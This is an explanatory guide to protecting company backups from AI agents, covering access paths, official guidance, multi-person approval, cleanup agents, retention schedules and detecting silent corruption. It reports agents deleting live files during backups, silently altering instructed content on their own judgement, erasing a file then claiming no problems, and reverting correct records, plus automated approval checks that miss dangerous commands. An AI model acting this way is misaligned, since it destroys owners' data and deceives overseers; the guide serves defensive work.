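To stop an agent from reaching the backup account through the password manager, the owner sets a new password for the account's root user and writes it on paper. The old password can't be kept because the password manager may store earlier versions of its entries. The owner also replaces the login codes with a hardware key, a small device that a person must touch to log in, and puts it in the office safe with the paper. AWS sends password resets to the root user's email address, so the owner chooses an address whose inbox nobody opens on the developer's laptop.

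The owner closes the path through the pipeline by replacing the pipeline's role in the company account with one that works only in production. The company account rarely needs changes, and the owner can make them by hand on a computer where no agent runs.

The owner then follows the arrows again and finds that the agent can still wreck production and upload useless files, but has no path to deleting the nightly copies. A compliance-mode lock on the bucket would have protected the copies from deletion even with both paths open, but an agent that reached the company account could still have closed the backup account.

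The diagram contains only the arrows the firm knows about, so it can't reveal an unknown software flaw. It also goes out of date whenever somebody adds a tool or gives an agent a new task, so the firm should redraw it then. With six people, that takes perhaps an hour.

### What official guidance asks for

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017, regularly updated since) sets the clearest requirements. It covers eight kinds of protection, including backups. Level zero is for organisations with overall weaknesses, and levels one to three are increasingly strict. Levels one to three all require organisations to store backups securely and test restoring them, but they differ in who can damage the backups.

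| Level | Who may still be able to change or delete backups | Does this stop an agent with production administrator rights? |
|---|---|---|
| One | Any account with administrator privileges | No |
| Two | Backup administrators only | Yes, if the agent isn't also a backup administrator |
| Three | Nobody during the retention period | Yes |

A company can therefore meet level one while its agent is able to delete every backup. Level three amounts to a compliance-mode lock. The model also covers where administrators work. Even level one requires them to do privileged work in a separate environment from their everyday work, and level three adds dedicated secure workstations. A company whose developers run agents on the computers they use for administration fails this requirement at every level.

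The NCSC's November 2024 principles for cloud backup services and their customers suggest several ways to protect backups from destruction, such as refusing deletions until a backup expires, keeping deleted backups recoverable for a while, or delaying deletions and raising an alert. The strictest option bars all of the customer's accounts, including those of administrators and automated tools, from deleting backups. Any exception needs authorisation through a separate channel that the customer and the service agreed in advance. The guidance was written with ransomware in mind, but this ban would also apply to an AI agent holding any of the customer's credentials.

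NCSC also warns that an attacker can lock the customer out of the backups instead of deleting them. It recommends keeping a separate way to access the backups when all the customer's systems are down, and a paper copy of the master encryption key. The backup service should also send alerts about attempts to delete many backups, stop backups or change retention settings, even if the attempts fail.

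The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with CISA and four other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance tells organisations to give agents the fewest privileges that their task requires and to prohibit them from changing those privileges. It also says that a person should approve any deletion of critical records, and that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

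The six agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many companies already ignore this advice. Giving an agent administrator rights over a customer database goes far beyond what the agencies recommend, however well the database is backed up.

### Requiring a second person to approve deletions

A company sometimes has to change retention or delete a backup that no lock protects. Without an approval rule, one Azure backup administrator can stop a backup and delete its data immediately, according to Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup*. Azure's Resource Guard adds a second person. Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* describes how it works:

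1. A security administrator creates the guard, and the backup administrator links the backup vault to it.
2. When the backup administrator wants to delete a backup, they ask the security administrator for access to the guard.
3. The security administrator temporarily gives them a role that permits protected operations.
4. Azure checks that role and carries out the deletion. Without the role, it refuses.
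5. The security administrator takes the role away, or a tool does so after a set time.

The guard always covers removing its own protection and turning off the recovery of deleted backups. The company can exclude other operations, including deleting backups, reducing retention and disabling immutability, so it should check that nobody has done so.

Someone other than the backup administrator must own the guard. The guard can be in the same subscription as the vault, in another subscription, or in another tenant, which is a separate Microsoft directory with its own users. Microsoft rates a separate tenant as the most secure option, and only that option also protects against an agent that controls the company's main directory.

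The approval in step 3 gives the backup administrator a role for a limited period, so an agent working under that administrator's login could use the same role to delete a different backup. The security administrator should keep the period short, and the backup administrator should stop any agents first. The guard also protects only backups in the vault, so an agent can still delete the live database without approval.

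AWS's multi-party approval covers access for recovery rather than deletions. AWS advises giving each user only one of three roles (requester, administrator or approver), which is a sensible rule for deletions too. Since May 2026, approvers have also had to enter a six-digit code from an email when they vote (AWS (2026)). An agent that reads an approver's email can see that code, so companies should keep agents out of approvers' mailboxes.

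### Approvers who click yes

Approval is only useful if the approver reads the request. Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests, and only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

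The testers were working on a practice project with nothing of their own to lose, so people guarding real backups would probably do better. But experience and care in other work don't guarantee close attention to approval requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't.

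*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that people who keep approving an agent's requests may be tired or under pressure to deliver, and may not trust the agent any more than before. Requests to delete a backup should therefore be rare. Old backups should expire on schedule without anyone's approval, since a weekly request would soon become routine. People seem to look harder at bigger decisions, and Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Each deletion request should name the backup and its date, and state how many others will remain.

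A company could use another agent as the approver. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), far more than the testers did. Anthropic was testing its own product, though it published the counts for each kind of disagreement. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands the check missed, so adding an inattentive person to the check would still have let 110 through, reducing the share missed only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

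An 11% miss rate is too high for protecting the last copy of a database, especially if the agent tries again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 30% of the time (1 − 0.89³). *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark with deliberately ambiguous prompts in which other automated reviewers also missed some attempts by agents to exceed their authority.

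The six agencies recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Anthropic likewise advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves. Deleting the last good backup is a high-stakes action. An approving agent can still reject bad requests before they reach a person, but the owner should show on the diagram that the requesting agent may be able to persuade it.

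### The cheapest arrangement that passes

A small team in which the same two people do everything can pass the path test without another employee or a second cloud provider. The cheapest arrangement for a company already on AWS is a bucket in its existing account with a 30-day lock in compliance mode and encryption keys that AWS manages. This passes as long as the account is outside any AWS organisation and the owner keeps the root password and hardware key away from any computer that runs an agent.

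If each nightly copy is 10 gigabytes and the bucket deletes copies after 31 days, it holds about 310 gigabytes. At $0.023 per gigabyte per month, that costs about $7 a month. A hardware key costs perhaps $30 once, and a second one in another building is worth having in case the first gets lost.

For the same monthly price, the owner can put the bucket, with its write-only policy, in a second AWS account. This takes an extra afternoon but is worth it because the alert on the age of the newest backup can then run where the agent can't turn it off. The owner should sign up for the account separately instead of creating it through the company's AWS organisation, so that the management account has no access role in it. The new account needs its own payment method and an email address that somebody reads.

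This works even for a one-person business. The owner and the agent may share a laptop, but the owner rarely needs to log in to the backup account, because production uploads the backups and the bucket deletes expired ones. When a login is needed, the owner can use a different computer, or close the agent first and log out afterwards.

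## Agents that clean up storage and manage backups

A company can keep most agents away from its backups, but an agent whose job is to free space or cut the cloud bill has to be able to delete things. Old backups look like the best things to delete because they are large, people rarely read them, and no running system uses them.

Advice on cutting cloud costs encourages deleting old and orphaned snapshots. Trend Micro's *EBS Volumes Too Old Snapshots* describes an automated check that flags AWS disk snapshots more than 30 days old for removal. According to *Finding savings*, by CloudFix, which sells cost-cutting software, a snapshot is "orphaned" once somebody deletes the disk it came from, and is safe to delete if nothing else uses it. But that snapshot may be the only remaining copy of the disk's data. nOps also sells cost-cutting software and offers *One-Click Bulk Clean Up Orphaned and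 Unused EBS Snapshots*.

Some orphaned snapshots, whose original disk has been deleted, are kept on purpose. After a disk is deleted, an age-based AWS snapshot policy keeps deleting its old snapshots but always leaves the last one, according to an AWS employee in the help-forum thread *Lifecycle Manager*. Compute Optimizer, AWS's cost-saving service, takes a snapshot of an unused disk before deleting it. In both cases, a second cleanup tool could wrongly treat the remaining snapshot as waste. AWS (2026) now tags the snapshots that Compute Optimizer makes, but the tag only helps if the second tool checks for it.

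Javed, a consultant, describes a more careful cleanup in *Why a deleted backup Lambda kept billing 9,400 EBS snapshots*. A client was paying $1,830 a month for snapshots from a backup program it had retired 13 months earlier. Before deleting them, Javed's team examined a sample of 20, because an orphaned snapshot can be the last copy of a system that was just moved. All 20 were taken at least nine months before their disks were deleted, and no machine image or current backup used them.

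Those checks showed that no running system needed the snapshots, but not that the data existed elsewhere. It probably did, since the client had moved the application to another service. Javed doesn't explain why there were 9,408 snapshots, when two disks with daily snapshots for 400 days would produce about 800.

### What the deployed tools can delete

AWS Compute Optimizer can delete disks on a schedule, but it follows fixed rules rather than using an AI model to decide. AWS introduced the scheduling feature in November 2025 (AWS, 2025). According to AWS's *Recommended actions*, the service recommends deleting a disk after 32 days without being attached to a server. A person can apply ten recommendations at a time, while a scheduled rule can have 100 in progress per account and region.

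A rule can select disks by criteria such as size, region, tag or expected saving, but AWS's *Automation rules* lists no test for whether another copy exists. A rule with no criteria applies to every suggestion of the chosen type, in every region where the service runs. Customers can undo a deletion only while they still have the snapshot that Compute Optimizer took before deleting the disk, according to AWS's *Automation events*. AWS also has a managed service that deletes unattached disks after seven days by default and lets the customer switch off the snapshot, according to AWS's *Compute Optimizer recommendations supported by Trusted Remediator*.

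AWS's FinOps Agent, in preview since 2026, uses an AI model to investigate costs and suggest savings, such as deleting unattached disks. ("FinOps" is the industry's name for managing cloud spending.) AWS's *Agent guardrail controls* lists only three actions that affect anything outside the agent: creating a ticket in the task tracker Jira, commenting on one, and posting a message on Slack. A person must approve tickets and comments when the agent is working in a chat, but not when it is running a scheduled task.

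The permissions in AWS's *FinOpsAgentAgentPolicy* don't let the agent delete disks or snapshots. But according to a post on AWS's financial management blog, if the agent deletes an unused disk, it can restore the disk from a snapshot. This is probably a confusion with Compute Optimizer, and the permissions are the more reliable source. A company should still check who acts on the agent's tickets, because a second agent with wider permissions might carry them out without question.

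Backup companies have added AI assistants too. In Advanced mode, Veeam's assistant can read data and perform non-destructive operations by default, but an administrator has to enable "full administrative access" before it can modify or delete anything.

Veeam also lets outside agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to software. Veeam promised at the announcement to keep read-only functions separate from "future controlled actions", and StorageReview reported that the first version focused on reading. But Glama's *Veeam Intelligence MCP Server*, a copy of the project's description, lists a second Veeam server with some tools that can change settings or overwrite data.

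Unofficial connections can let agents do more. PolicyLayer's *Veeam VBR v13 MCP Server* catalogues one with 328 tools and classes 28 of them as destructive, including one called DeleteBackup. PolicyLayer, which sells security software, marks the entry as unverified. Google Cloud's *MCP Reference* documents an official MCP server for Google's backup service. Google Cloud's *Use the Backup and DR remote MCP server* recommends giving agents that use it a separate identity, so that the owner can control and monitor their access.

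### Two cleanups that deleted the originals

In August 2026, a developer asked Claude Opus 5 to back up a Windows computer. The agent decided it had put the backup in the wrong place and deleted a folder it mistook for the misplaced copy. The folder was the developer's own profile, which the agent's command line listed under an unfamiliar Unix-style path. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* relies on the developer's Reddit post. The developer wrote there that the agent wiped the "entire drive", but the command named only the profile folder.

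The Claude Code case of September 2026 also began with a copy, when a developer asked the agent to refresh a mirror of a project. The fullest account is Antipov's (2026) *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. The existing script couldn't refresh the mirror, so the agent wrote its own to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 directory junctions, and the agent's script followed them into the live project.

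The script logged 55,550 deleted files. According to the developer, only 7,332 belonged to the mirror and the other 48,218 were live. The developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server to replace the damaged Git history. Nobody has independently confirmed these counts.

Both agents were deleting something they had identified as a spare copy. A person asked to approve "delete the old mirror" would probably have agreed. A list of the files' real locations, with every junction resolved, would have shown that most of them were outside the mirror.

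### Separating the proposal from the deletion

A safer arrangement lets the agent look for savings without giving it permission to delete anything:

1. **Proposal.** The agent lists each item's exact identifier and its reason for deleting it.
2. **Check.** An ordinary program, with no AI model in it, looks up each item's age and source. It rejects items younger than a minimum retention period and any deletion that would leave too few copies.
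3. **Volume limit.** The program stops the whole batch if it is unusually large.
4. **Quarantine.** A different identity, which the agent can't use, makes the approved items unavailable but keeps them for, say, 30 days.
5. **Deletion.** That identity permanently deletes whatever nobody has reclaimed.

| Protection | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written proposal | Vague or misdirected commands | A wrong item with a convincing reason |
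| Minimum retention | Deletion of recent backups | An old backup that is the last copy |
| Minimum number of copies | Deletion of the last copy | Copies that exist but don't work |
| Volume limit | A sudden mass deletion | Many small batches |
| Different identity | An agent that skips the checks | A bad list that passed them |
| Quarantine | Mistakes that somebody notices in time | The loss of data that people rarely use |

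The program must check the whole list together. If a disk has two snapshots, A and B, a program that checks them separately will approve deleting A because B exists, then approve deleting B because A exists. Let *C*(*s*) be the set of usable copies of source *s*, *L* the proposed list, *Q* the items already in quarantine and *m* the minimum number of copies. The program should approve the list only if, for every source:

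|*C*(*s*) − (*L* ∪ *Q*)| ≥ *m*

Existing products provide parts of this arrangement. Cloud Custodian, an open-source cleanup tool, can limit how much a rule affects. In an example from its *Advanced Usage* documentation, a rule that deletes old logs stops before deleting anything if it would affect more than 5% of them. Compute Optimizer uses a separate role for deletions, according to AWS's *Getting Started*, but an agent that can write the rules still controls what that role deletes.

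The backup company Druva blocks deletion of a server's newest recovery point. Druva's *EC2 backups deletion failed with error* explains that the next backup depends on it, so the block may not cover a retired system that has no next backup. Azure Backup quarantines deleted backups, keeping them recoverable for a set period. Microsoft's *Configure and manage soft delete in Azure Backup* says this is now on by default and that customers can't switch it off through the Azure website, except for one type of vault.

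A retention lock should sit beneath all of these steps, since it still works if the checking program has a bug.

### Sixty orphans among 400 snapshots

The hotel chain has 400 disk snapshots, and its cost-cutting agent proposes deleting 60 as orphaned. Of these, 57 came from six disks of an old website whose data the chain has moved elsewhere. The other three are the only copies of the data from a loyalty scheme that the chain retired 14 months ago, one for each of the scheme's three disks. The chain may need them if a former member disputes a points balance.

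| Rule | Does it save the three snapshots? |
|---|---|
| Keep everything for at least 90 days | No, they are 14 months old |
| Keep at least 100 snapshots in the account | No, 340 would remain |
| Keep snapshots that a machine image uses | No, no image uses these |
| Keep at least one snapshot of every source disk | Yes |
| Have a different identity delete them | No, it would carry out the approved list |
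| Quarantine them for 30 days | Only if somebody needs or recognises them in that time |
| Stop any batch above 10% of all snapshots | Only if the person who reviews the batch recognises them |

The machine-image rule resembles the one in Turbot's *Enforce AWS EC2 Snapshots Active*, which deletes any snapshot that no image refers to. The volume limit would stop this batch, because it contains 60 of the 400 snapshots, or 15%. But if the agent sent four batches of 15, each would contain less than 4.3% of the remaining snapshots, so the limit should also cover total deletions over a week or month.

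Keeping one snapshot per source disk holds back the three from the loyalty scheme and the newest from each of the website's six disks. The chain can delete the other 51 and ask somebody to review these nine, which is much more realistic than asking them to review all 60.

Tags would help that person. AWS's *Cleaning up backups* calls tagging a prerequisite for cleanup and suggests emailing owners before a scheduled deletion. After the cleanup Javed describes, the client began tagging every new snapshot with its owner, the program that made it and the date after which it was safe to delete. Snapshots of long-retired systems often predate such a policy, so someone should review untagged snapshots before they are deleted.

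### Lifecycle rules

Under a lifecycle rule, a storage service automatically moves or deletes files once they reach a certain age. An agent that changes a rule can delete thousands of backups without sending a delete request.

Suppose the hotel chain keeps seven years of nightly exports, or 2,555 files, which it copied to a new S3 bucket 80 days ago. An agent shortens the bucket's deletion rule from seven years to 90 days. S3 counts a file's age from its arrival in the bucket, so it deletes nothing at first. About ten days later, all 2,555 files reach the limit and S3 starts to delete them, leaving only the exports made since the move.

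An agent that deletes files by changing a lifecycle rule sends no delete requests, so a limit on those requests won't stop it. The checking program should treat a rule change as a proposal to delete every file the new rule would ever match, and apply the same tests it applies to other proposed deletions. S3 has a separate permission for changing lifecycle rules, which a cleanup agent shouldn't have.

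If the bucket has versioning, the rule only hides the current files. The chain can recover them until another rule removes old versions, and a retention lock prevents that removal while it lasts. Azure Backup can also recover many recovery points that a policy change deletes, though Microsoft lists exceptions, including log backups for two kinds of database.

According to AWS, if somebody manually deletes a snapshot under a policy that keeps a fixed number of them, AWS's snapshot manager also deletes the oldest one. An agent that deletes one snapshot could therefore cause the owner to lose two.

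### Measuring more than money saved

An agent judged only on money saved gets credit for deleting a backup. Deletion lowers the next bill, but it may be years before anyone needs the backup, if anyone ever does.

Say the three loyalty-scheme snapshots take up 300 gigabytes. At the $0.05 per gigabyte a month that CloudFix quotes, deleting them saves $180 a year. If the chain has a 1% chance each year of needing them, and not having them would cost $50,000, keeping them avoids an average loss of $500 a year. Deletion saves money on average only if the yearly chance is below 0.36%. Apart from the storage price, these figures are invented, and few companies could estimate the real ones. That is a good reason to set a fixed minimum number of copies instead of asking an agent to weigh the risk.

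Even the savings from cleanup may be overstated. AWS snapshots share unchanged data, so deleting one may not reduce the bill if another snapshot still uses that data, as AWS's *Modify Amazon EBS snapshots* explains. Compute Optimizer's dashboard reports estimated savings rather than the actual drop in the bill. A company should compare its bills before and after the cleanup, and count how often the checks reject the agent's proposals or somebody reclaims an item from quarantine.

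## Silent corruption and the length of retention

Deletion limits and retention locks do not stop an agent that leaves a record in place but changes its contents. Suppose the hotel chain has an agent put guests' dates of birth into a standard format. The agent starts at 16:00 on 1 March and works through some of the records each day. It sometimes swaps the day and the month, so a birth date of 4 March becomes 3 April. Of the 365 dates in an ordinary year, 132 become a different valid date when swapped.

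No rows disappear, and the backups stay the same size. Each night's backup job runs on time and stores the wrong dates under a 30-day lock. The last clean backup, made at 02:00 on 1 March, expires at 02:00 on 31 March. If nobody has noticed by then, all 30 locked backups in the chain contain the wrong dates.

### When a clean copy remains

Call the moment the damage starts *t*. Let *D* be the detection delay, the time from *t* until somebody discovers the damage, and let *g* be the time between the last clean backup and *t*. When somebody discovers the damage, the last clean backup is *D* + *g* old. If the retention period is *R*, and the system deletes backups once it ends, a clean copy remains only if:

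*D* + *g* < *R*

In the example *g* is 14 hours and *R* is 30 days, so somebody has to notice within 29 days and 10 hours.

The chain chooses *R* and the backup schedule, but it can only guess at *D*. Suppose delays average 20 days and follow an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of discovery on any given day stays the same however long the damage has gone unnoticed. Neglecting *g*, the chance that no clean copy remains is:

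P(*D* > *R*) = e^(−*R*/20)

With 30-day retention this is e^(−1.5), or about 22%. With 90-day retention it is e^(−4.5), or about 1%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of an exponential distribution. If the average stays at 20 days, but 90% of cases are discovered after an average of 5 days and the other 10% after an average of 155 days, then thirty-day retention fails in about 8.5% of cases and 90-day retention in 5.6%. Reducing the failure rate to 1% takes a full year of retention. This distribution is probably more realistic, since people spot some errors immediately and find others only when they happen to need the record.

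### How models change data without deleting it

In the damage reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, some agents replaced source code with placeholders, or replaced real content with data they had generated. One agent erased a file and immediately told its user that no problems had occurred.

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this kind of damage over long tasks. They gave a model a real document and an editing instruction, then told it in a fresh session to reverse the edit. In one task, the model split an organisation's accounts into separate files by expense type, then merged them back in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original, so they counted any difference in meaning as damage.

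The researchers ran ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 edits, on each of 310 sets of documents from 52 fields. They wrote a scoring program for each field, so that changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms did not affect the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowered the score a lot. They tested 19 models, including the four below. A severe error is a loss of at least 10 points in one round trip.

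| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a severe error within 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96% |

Severe errors caused about 80% of the damage, and in many other rounds the models returned the document almost intact. Someone checking only an agent's first few edits could therefore easily conclude that it is reliable. Weaker models mostly dropped content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors. A row count would catch missing content but not these errors.

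Scores were lower on longer documents and longer tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 after 20 edits on documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) but 59.9 on documents ten times as long. In a longer test, its score fell to 58.7 after 100 edits. Giving four GPT models tools to edit files and run code lowered their final scores by about 6 points on average, though the tools were basic.

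These scores don't show how often agents damage business databases. Without tools, the models had to write out whole documents again, whereas an agent that changes one field with a database command leaves the other fields alone. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the work as a controlled way to evaluate long tasks. Newer models have also replaced those tested and probably score much higher, since OpenAI's models improved from 14.7 to 71.5 in 16 months.

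Better models may still change content without telling anyone. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already agreed. Claude Opus 5.5 silently weakened or altered the instructed content in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, against 5.8% for the other 13 models together. When AlShikh challenged the Claude models over 65 of these changes, their responses attributed about three-quarters of the changes to the model substituting its own judgement. The test covered drafts, not stored records, but an agent that saves such a draft as the signed version of a contract creates a false record.

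Editing tests have found smaller unrequested changes too. In *WordInferBench* (2026), agents had to work out from a Word document what to change. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 left the rest of the document intact in 89.6% of runs and made unrequested changes in the others. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that models asked only to correct an essay's grammar still significantly changed its meaning.

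Agents that update business systems can also pick the wrong record. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) describes an agent that assigned a personnel case to the wrong employee and other agents that created a new record after an update failed. The result can look consistent because every field is valid.

An agent may undo its own correct work. In a test case from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.6-Sol moved six current data files to cheaper storage and correctly recorded their new locations. It then read notes containing false accusations that it had made earlier mistakes. Although it had confirmed which copies were current, it changed the records to point to the outdated ones. Anyone who opened those files afterwards would get readable but outdated data.

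Keeping backups longer does not help with a record that was wrong from the start, because no backup contains a correct version. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 hidden failures in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. In one, a logging bug put error messages where a model was supposed to receive research notes. The model turned them into an analysis of a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face, which the system sent to its user as a normal report.

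### How long damage goes unnoticed

Nobody has measured, across many organisations, how long damage by AI agents typically goes unnoticed. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary software bugs, break-ins by people and Wu's one system.

*Data Integrity*, a chapter by Google's reliability engineers, reviews 19 of the company's data recoveries. The hardest involved slow corruption or deletion that people discovered weeks to months after the faulty software went live. Google also found that users or staff noticed most data integrity problems and account hijackings within 60 days. The chapter's cases are fairly old (2011 to 2013), and few companies have as many users to report a fault.

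In one of those cases, Google Music ran a new program on 6 February 2012 to delete the audio tracks that users had removed. The program also deleted about 600,000 references to tracks that users wanted to keep. A user reported skipped tracks on 6 March, 29 days later. If Google had kept only 30 days of backups, it would have had about a day left to save the last clean one.

Wu's incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The longest was a failure to copy backups to an external disk. A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the hidden failures, although the system had 4,286 automated tests. Wu included only failures that the automated indicators had missed, so this doesn't show that the tests were useless. Wu also classified the incidents with Claude as a collaborator and without independent reviewers. Even so, the delays show that a fault can go unnoticed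 for two months in a small, closely watched system.

The figures on break-ins come from far more cases. Kutscher reports that the median dwell time, from an intruder's entry to the discovery of the intrusion, was 14 days in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before. An exponential distribution with a mean of 20 days also has a median of about 14 days, so the earlier example isn't absurd. But the median was 122 days for both espionage cases and cases involving North Korean IT workers, and some intruders using BRICKSTORM malware went undetected for nearly 400 days.

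This is only a rough comparison. Dwell time starts with the break-in, which may come long before any damage, and intruders try to hide. But extortionists eventually announce themselves, which a mistaken agent may never do. The long delays are more informative than the median because they show how badly an average can mislead an owner choosing a retention period.

### Daily, weekly, monthly and yearly copies

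Keeping every nightly backup for years would cover long delays in detecting corruption, but it takes a lot of storage. A tiered schedule keeps recent copies close together and older ones further apart. For example, the hotel chain could keep daily copies for 14 days, weekly copies for eight weeks, monthly copies for a year and yearly copies for three years. The total is 14 + 8 + 12 + 3 = 37 copies, or slightly fewer if some copies count in two tiers.

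The table compares this with keeping daily copies for 90 days. The losses are the worst case if the chain restores its whole database to the newest clean copy.

| | Daily copies for 90 days | Tiered schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Copies stored | 90 | 37 |
| Loss if somebody finds the damage after 5 days | Up to 6 days of work | Up to 6 days of work |
| After 20 days | Up to 21 days | Up to 27 days |
| After 60 days | Up to 61 days | Up to 91 days |
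| After 200 days | No clean copy | Up to 231 days |
| After 400 days | No clean copy | Up to 766 days |

The tiered schedule reaches much further back with fewer than half as many copies, but its *g* is larger. If the damage began just before a monthly copy was made, the last clean copy is up to 31 days older, and restoring it also discards the month of good work done before the damage.

A tier that keeps copies for *R* days and makes one every *s* days guarantees a clean copy only when *D* is less than *R* − *s*. Yearly copies kept for three years therefore guarantee a clean copy for damage less than two years old. Under the mixed distribution of delays, the tiered schedule would fail in less than 0.1% of cases, compared with 5.6% for the 90 daily copies.

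Each tier also needs a lock that lasts as long as its copies. Long locks raise storage costs and keep personal data longer, so the chain may want to include only essential tables in its yearly copies.

An old copy must also be usable by itself. Many systems save space by storing one full backup and then only the changes. In an example from Google, restoring from a three-year-old full backup and the daily changes since would require processing more than 1,000 interdependent backups. Monthly and yearly copies should therefore be full ones. Each should also include a description of the database's structure, because current software may no longer be able to load a copy from two years ago.

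### Finding damage sooner

Shortening *D* by ten days improves the chance that a clean copy survives as much as lengthening *R* by ten days does, and it leaves less damage to repair. Only some of the most useful checks can catch a value that is wrong but plausible, like the swapped birth dates.

A checksum is a short code computed from data, and almost any change to the data produces a different code. Storage systems use checksums to detect hardware faults, which are common at large scale. Bacon reports in *Detection and Prevention of Silent Data Corruption in an Exabyte-scale Database System* that Google's Spanner database detects or prevents silent corruption from hardware several times a week. Checksums don't catch a wrong value written by an agent, because the update goes through the database normally and the storage system computes a new, valid checksum for it.

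To catch an agent silently corrupting data, the owner needs separate checksums for data that should no longer change, such as closed accounts, signed contracts and birth dates. A nightly program can recompute them and report differences. The program should keep the original checksums where the agent can't change them. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, the agent that redirected the file records to old data also redirected the recorded checksums, so a check against those would have passed.

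Business rules catch errors that make records inconsistent. For instance, the chain's payments should add up to its invoices, and no room should have two bookings for the same night. A database that enforces such a rule rejects the bad update immediately.

Telling the agent the rules is less reliable. Kalumin and Deshpande (2026), in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra to write commands for a database with six rules, one of which limited each instructor to five advisees. None of the 60 commands included a check when the prompts didn't mention the rules. When the prompts listed them, 55 of 60 did, but 40 of those would skip a forbidden change without reporting an error. Only one used the general method for keeping a check valid when several programs write at once. The researchers judged the commands by reading them and concluded that the database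 itself should enforce the rules.

Most databases can enforce only simple rules, so a separate program has to check more complex ones. Gmail runs most of its checks daily, and Google says that within 24 hours they detect bugs that make its stored data inconsistent. Google advises checking only rules whose violation would be devastating for users, because engineers give up on checks that also reject harmless changes. A rule on birth dates could reject 25/25/1980 but not 3 April.

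Planted test records are invented guests whose correct details the chain stores elsewhere. A nightly program looks them up and raises an alarm if any have changed. The chain should give some of them birthdays such as 4 March, since a guest born on 25 December can't reveal the swap. The planted guests also have to look real, or an agent might skip them. If damage hits a random share *f* of the records, *n* planted ones catch it with probability:

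1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

A hundred planted records would detect damage to 1% of the database about 63% of the time, but damage to 0.1% only about 10% of the time. They therefore work well for detecting an agent that works through a whole table, but would usually miss an occasional wrong edit.

The chain can also compare successive backups by restoring last night's copy beside an earlier one and counting the changed values in each column. If employees normally correct five birth dates a day and 300 change in one night, somebody should investigate. Google suggests a similar check for deletions, with an alarm that goes off when the total deletion rate exceeds ten times its usual 95th percentile.

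Slow damage can stay below such a threshold. Google gives the example of a bug that deletes ten rows a minute for weeks, which comes to 432,000 rows in 30 days. Also comparing last night's copy with one from a month ago would show the total. These comparisons also test whether the backups can be restored.

A person can compare a random sample of records with a source the agent can't edit, such as guests' passports at check-in or copies of their confirmation emails. The formula for planted records applies here too. If 1% of records are wrong, a weekly sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one wrong record, and the chance that four weekly samples include none is about 2%.

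The table shows how the checks deal with two plausible errors. In one, an agent swaps the day and month in existing guests' birth dates. In the other, it enters a new booking at $120 a night when the guest agreed to $130.

| Check | Swapped birth dates | Wrong price in a new booking |
|---|---|---|
| Checksums on data that shouldn't change | Catches them if birth dates are included | Misses it, because there is no earlier value |
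| Business rules | Miss a swap that gives a valid date | Catch it only if another record contains the agreed price |
| Planted test records | Catch them if the agent changes many guests' records | Miss it |
| Comparison of backups | Catches a large batch, but may miss a few | Misses it, because new bookings arrive every day |
| Random sample compared with an outside source | Catches them if the sample includes an affected guest | Catches it if the sample includes the booking |

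The checks can also fail silently. Wu found that 67 automated checks had been running empty commands for months and passing every time. A deliberately introduced error exposed the fault when it failed to set off a new check. An owner should test each of these checks the same way, for example by changing one planted guest's birthday and seeing whether the alarm goes off.

### Repairing part of the data

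Suppose the hotel chain discovers the wrong birth dates on 10 June, 101 days after the agent started. The 90 daily copies would all be damaged by then, but the tiered schedule still has a monthly copy from 02:00 on 1 March. Restoring the whole database from it would throw away 101 days of bookings. The chain should put back only the values that the agent changed:

1. Stop the agent, so that it can't damage the repaired records.
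2. Restore the old copy to a separate database.
3. Compare each guest's birth date in the old copy with the live one, and leave it alone if they match.
4. If they differ, check the database's log for the last change. If the agent made it, put back the old date. If a guest or an employee made it, keep the live date.
5. Send unclear cases to a person.

This doesn't help guests who registered after 1 March. If a guest gave the right date on 10 May and the agent swapped it on 20 May, the correct date is only in backups made between those days, even though those backups contain wrong dates for other guests. Google warns that each affected item may need to be restored to a different point in time. If the tiered schedule has already deleted those backups, the chain may have to ask the guest for the date.

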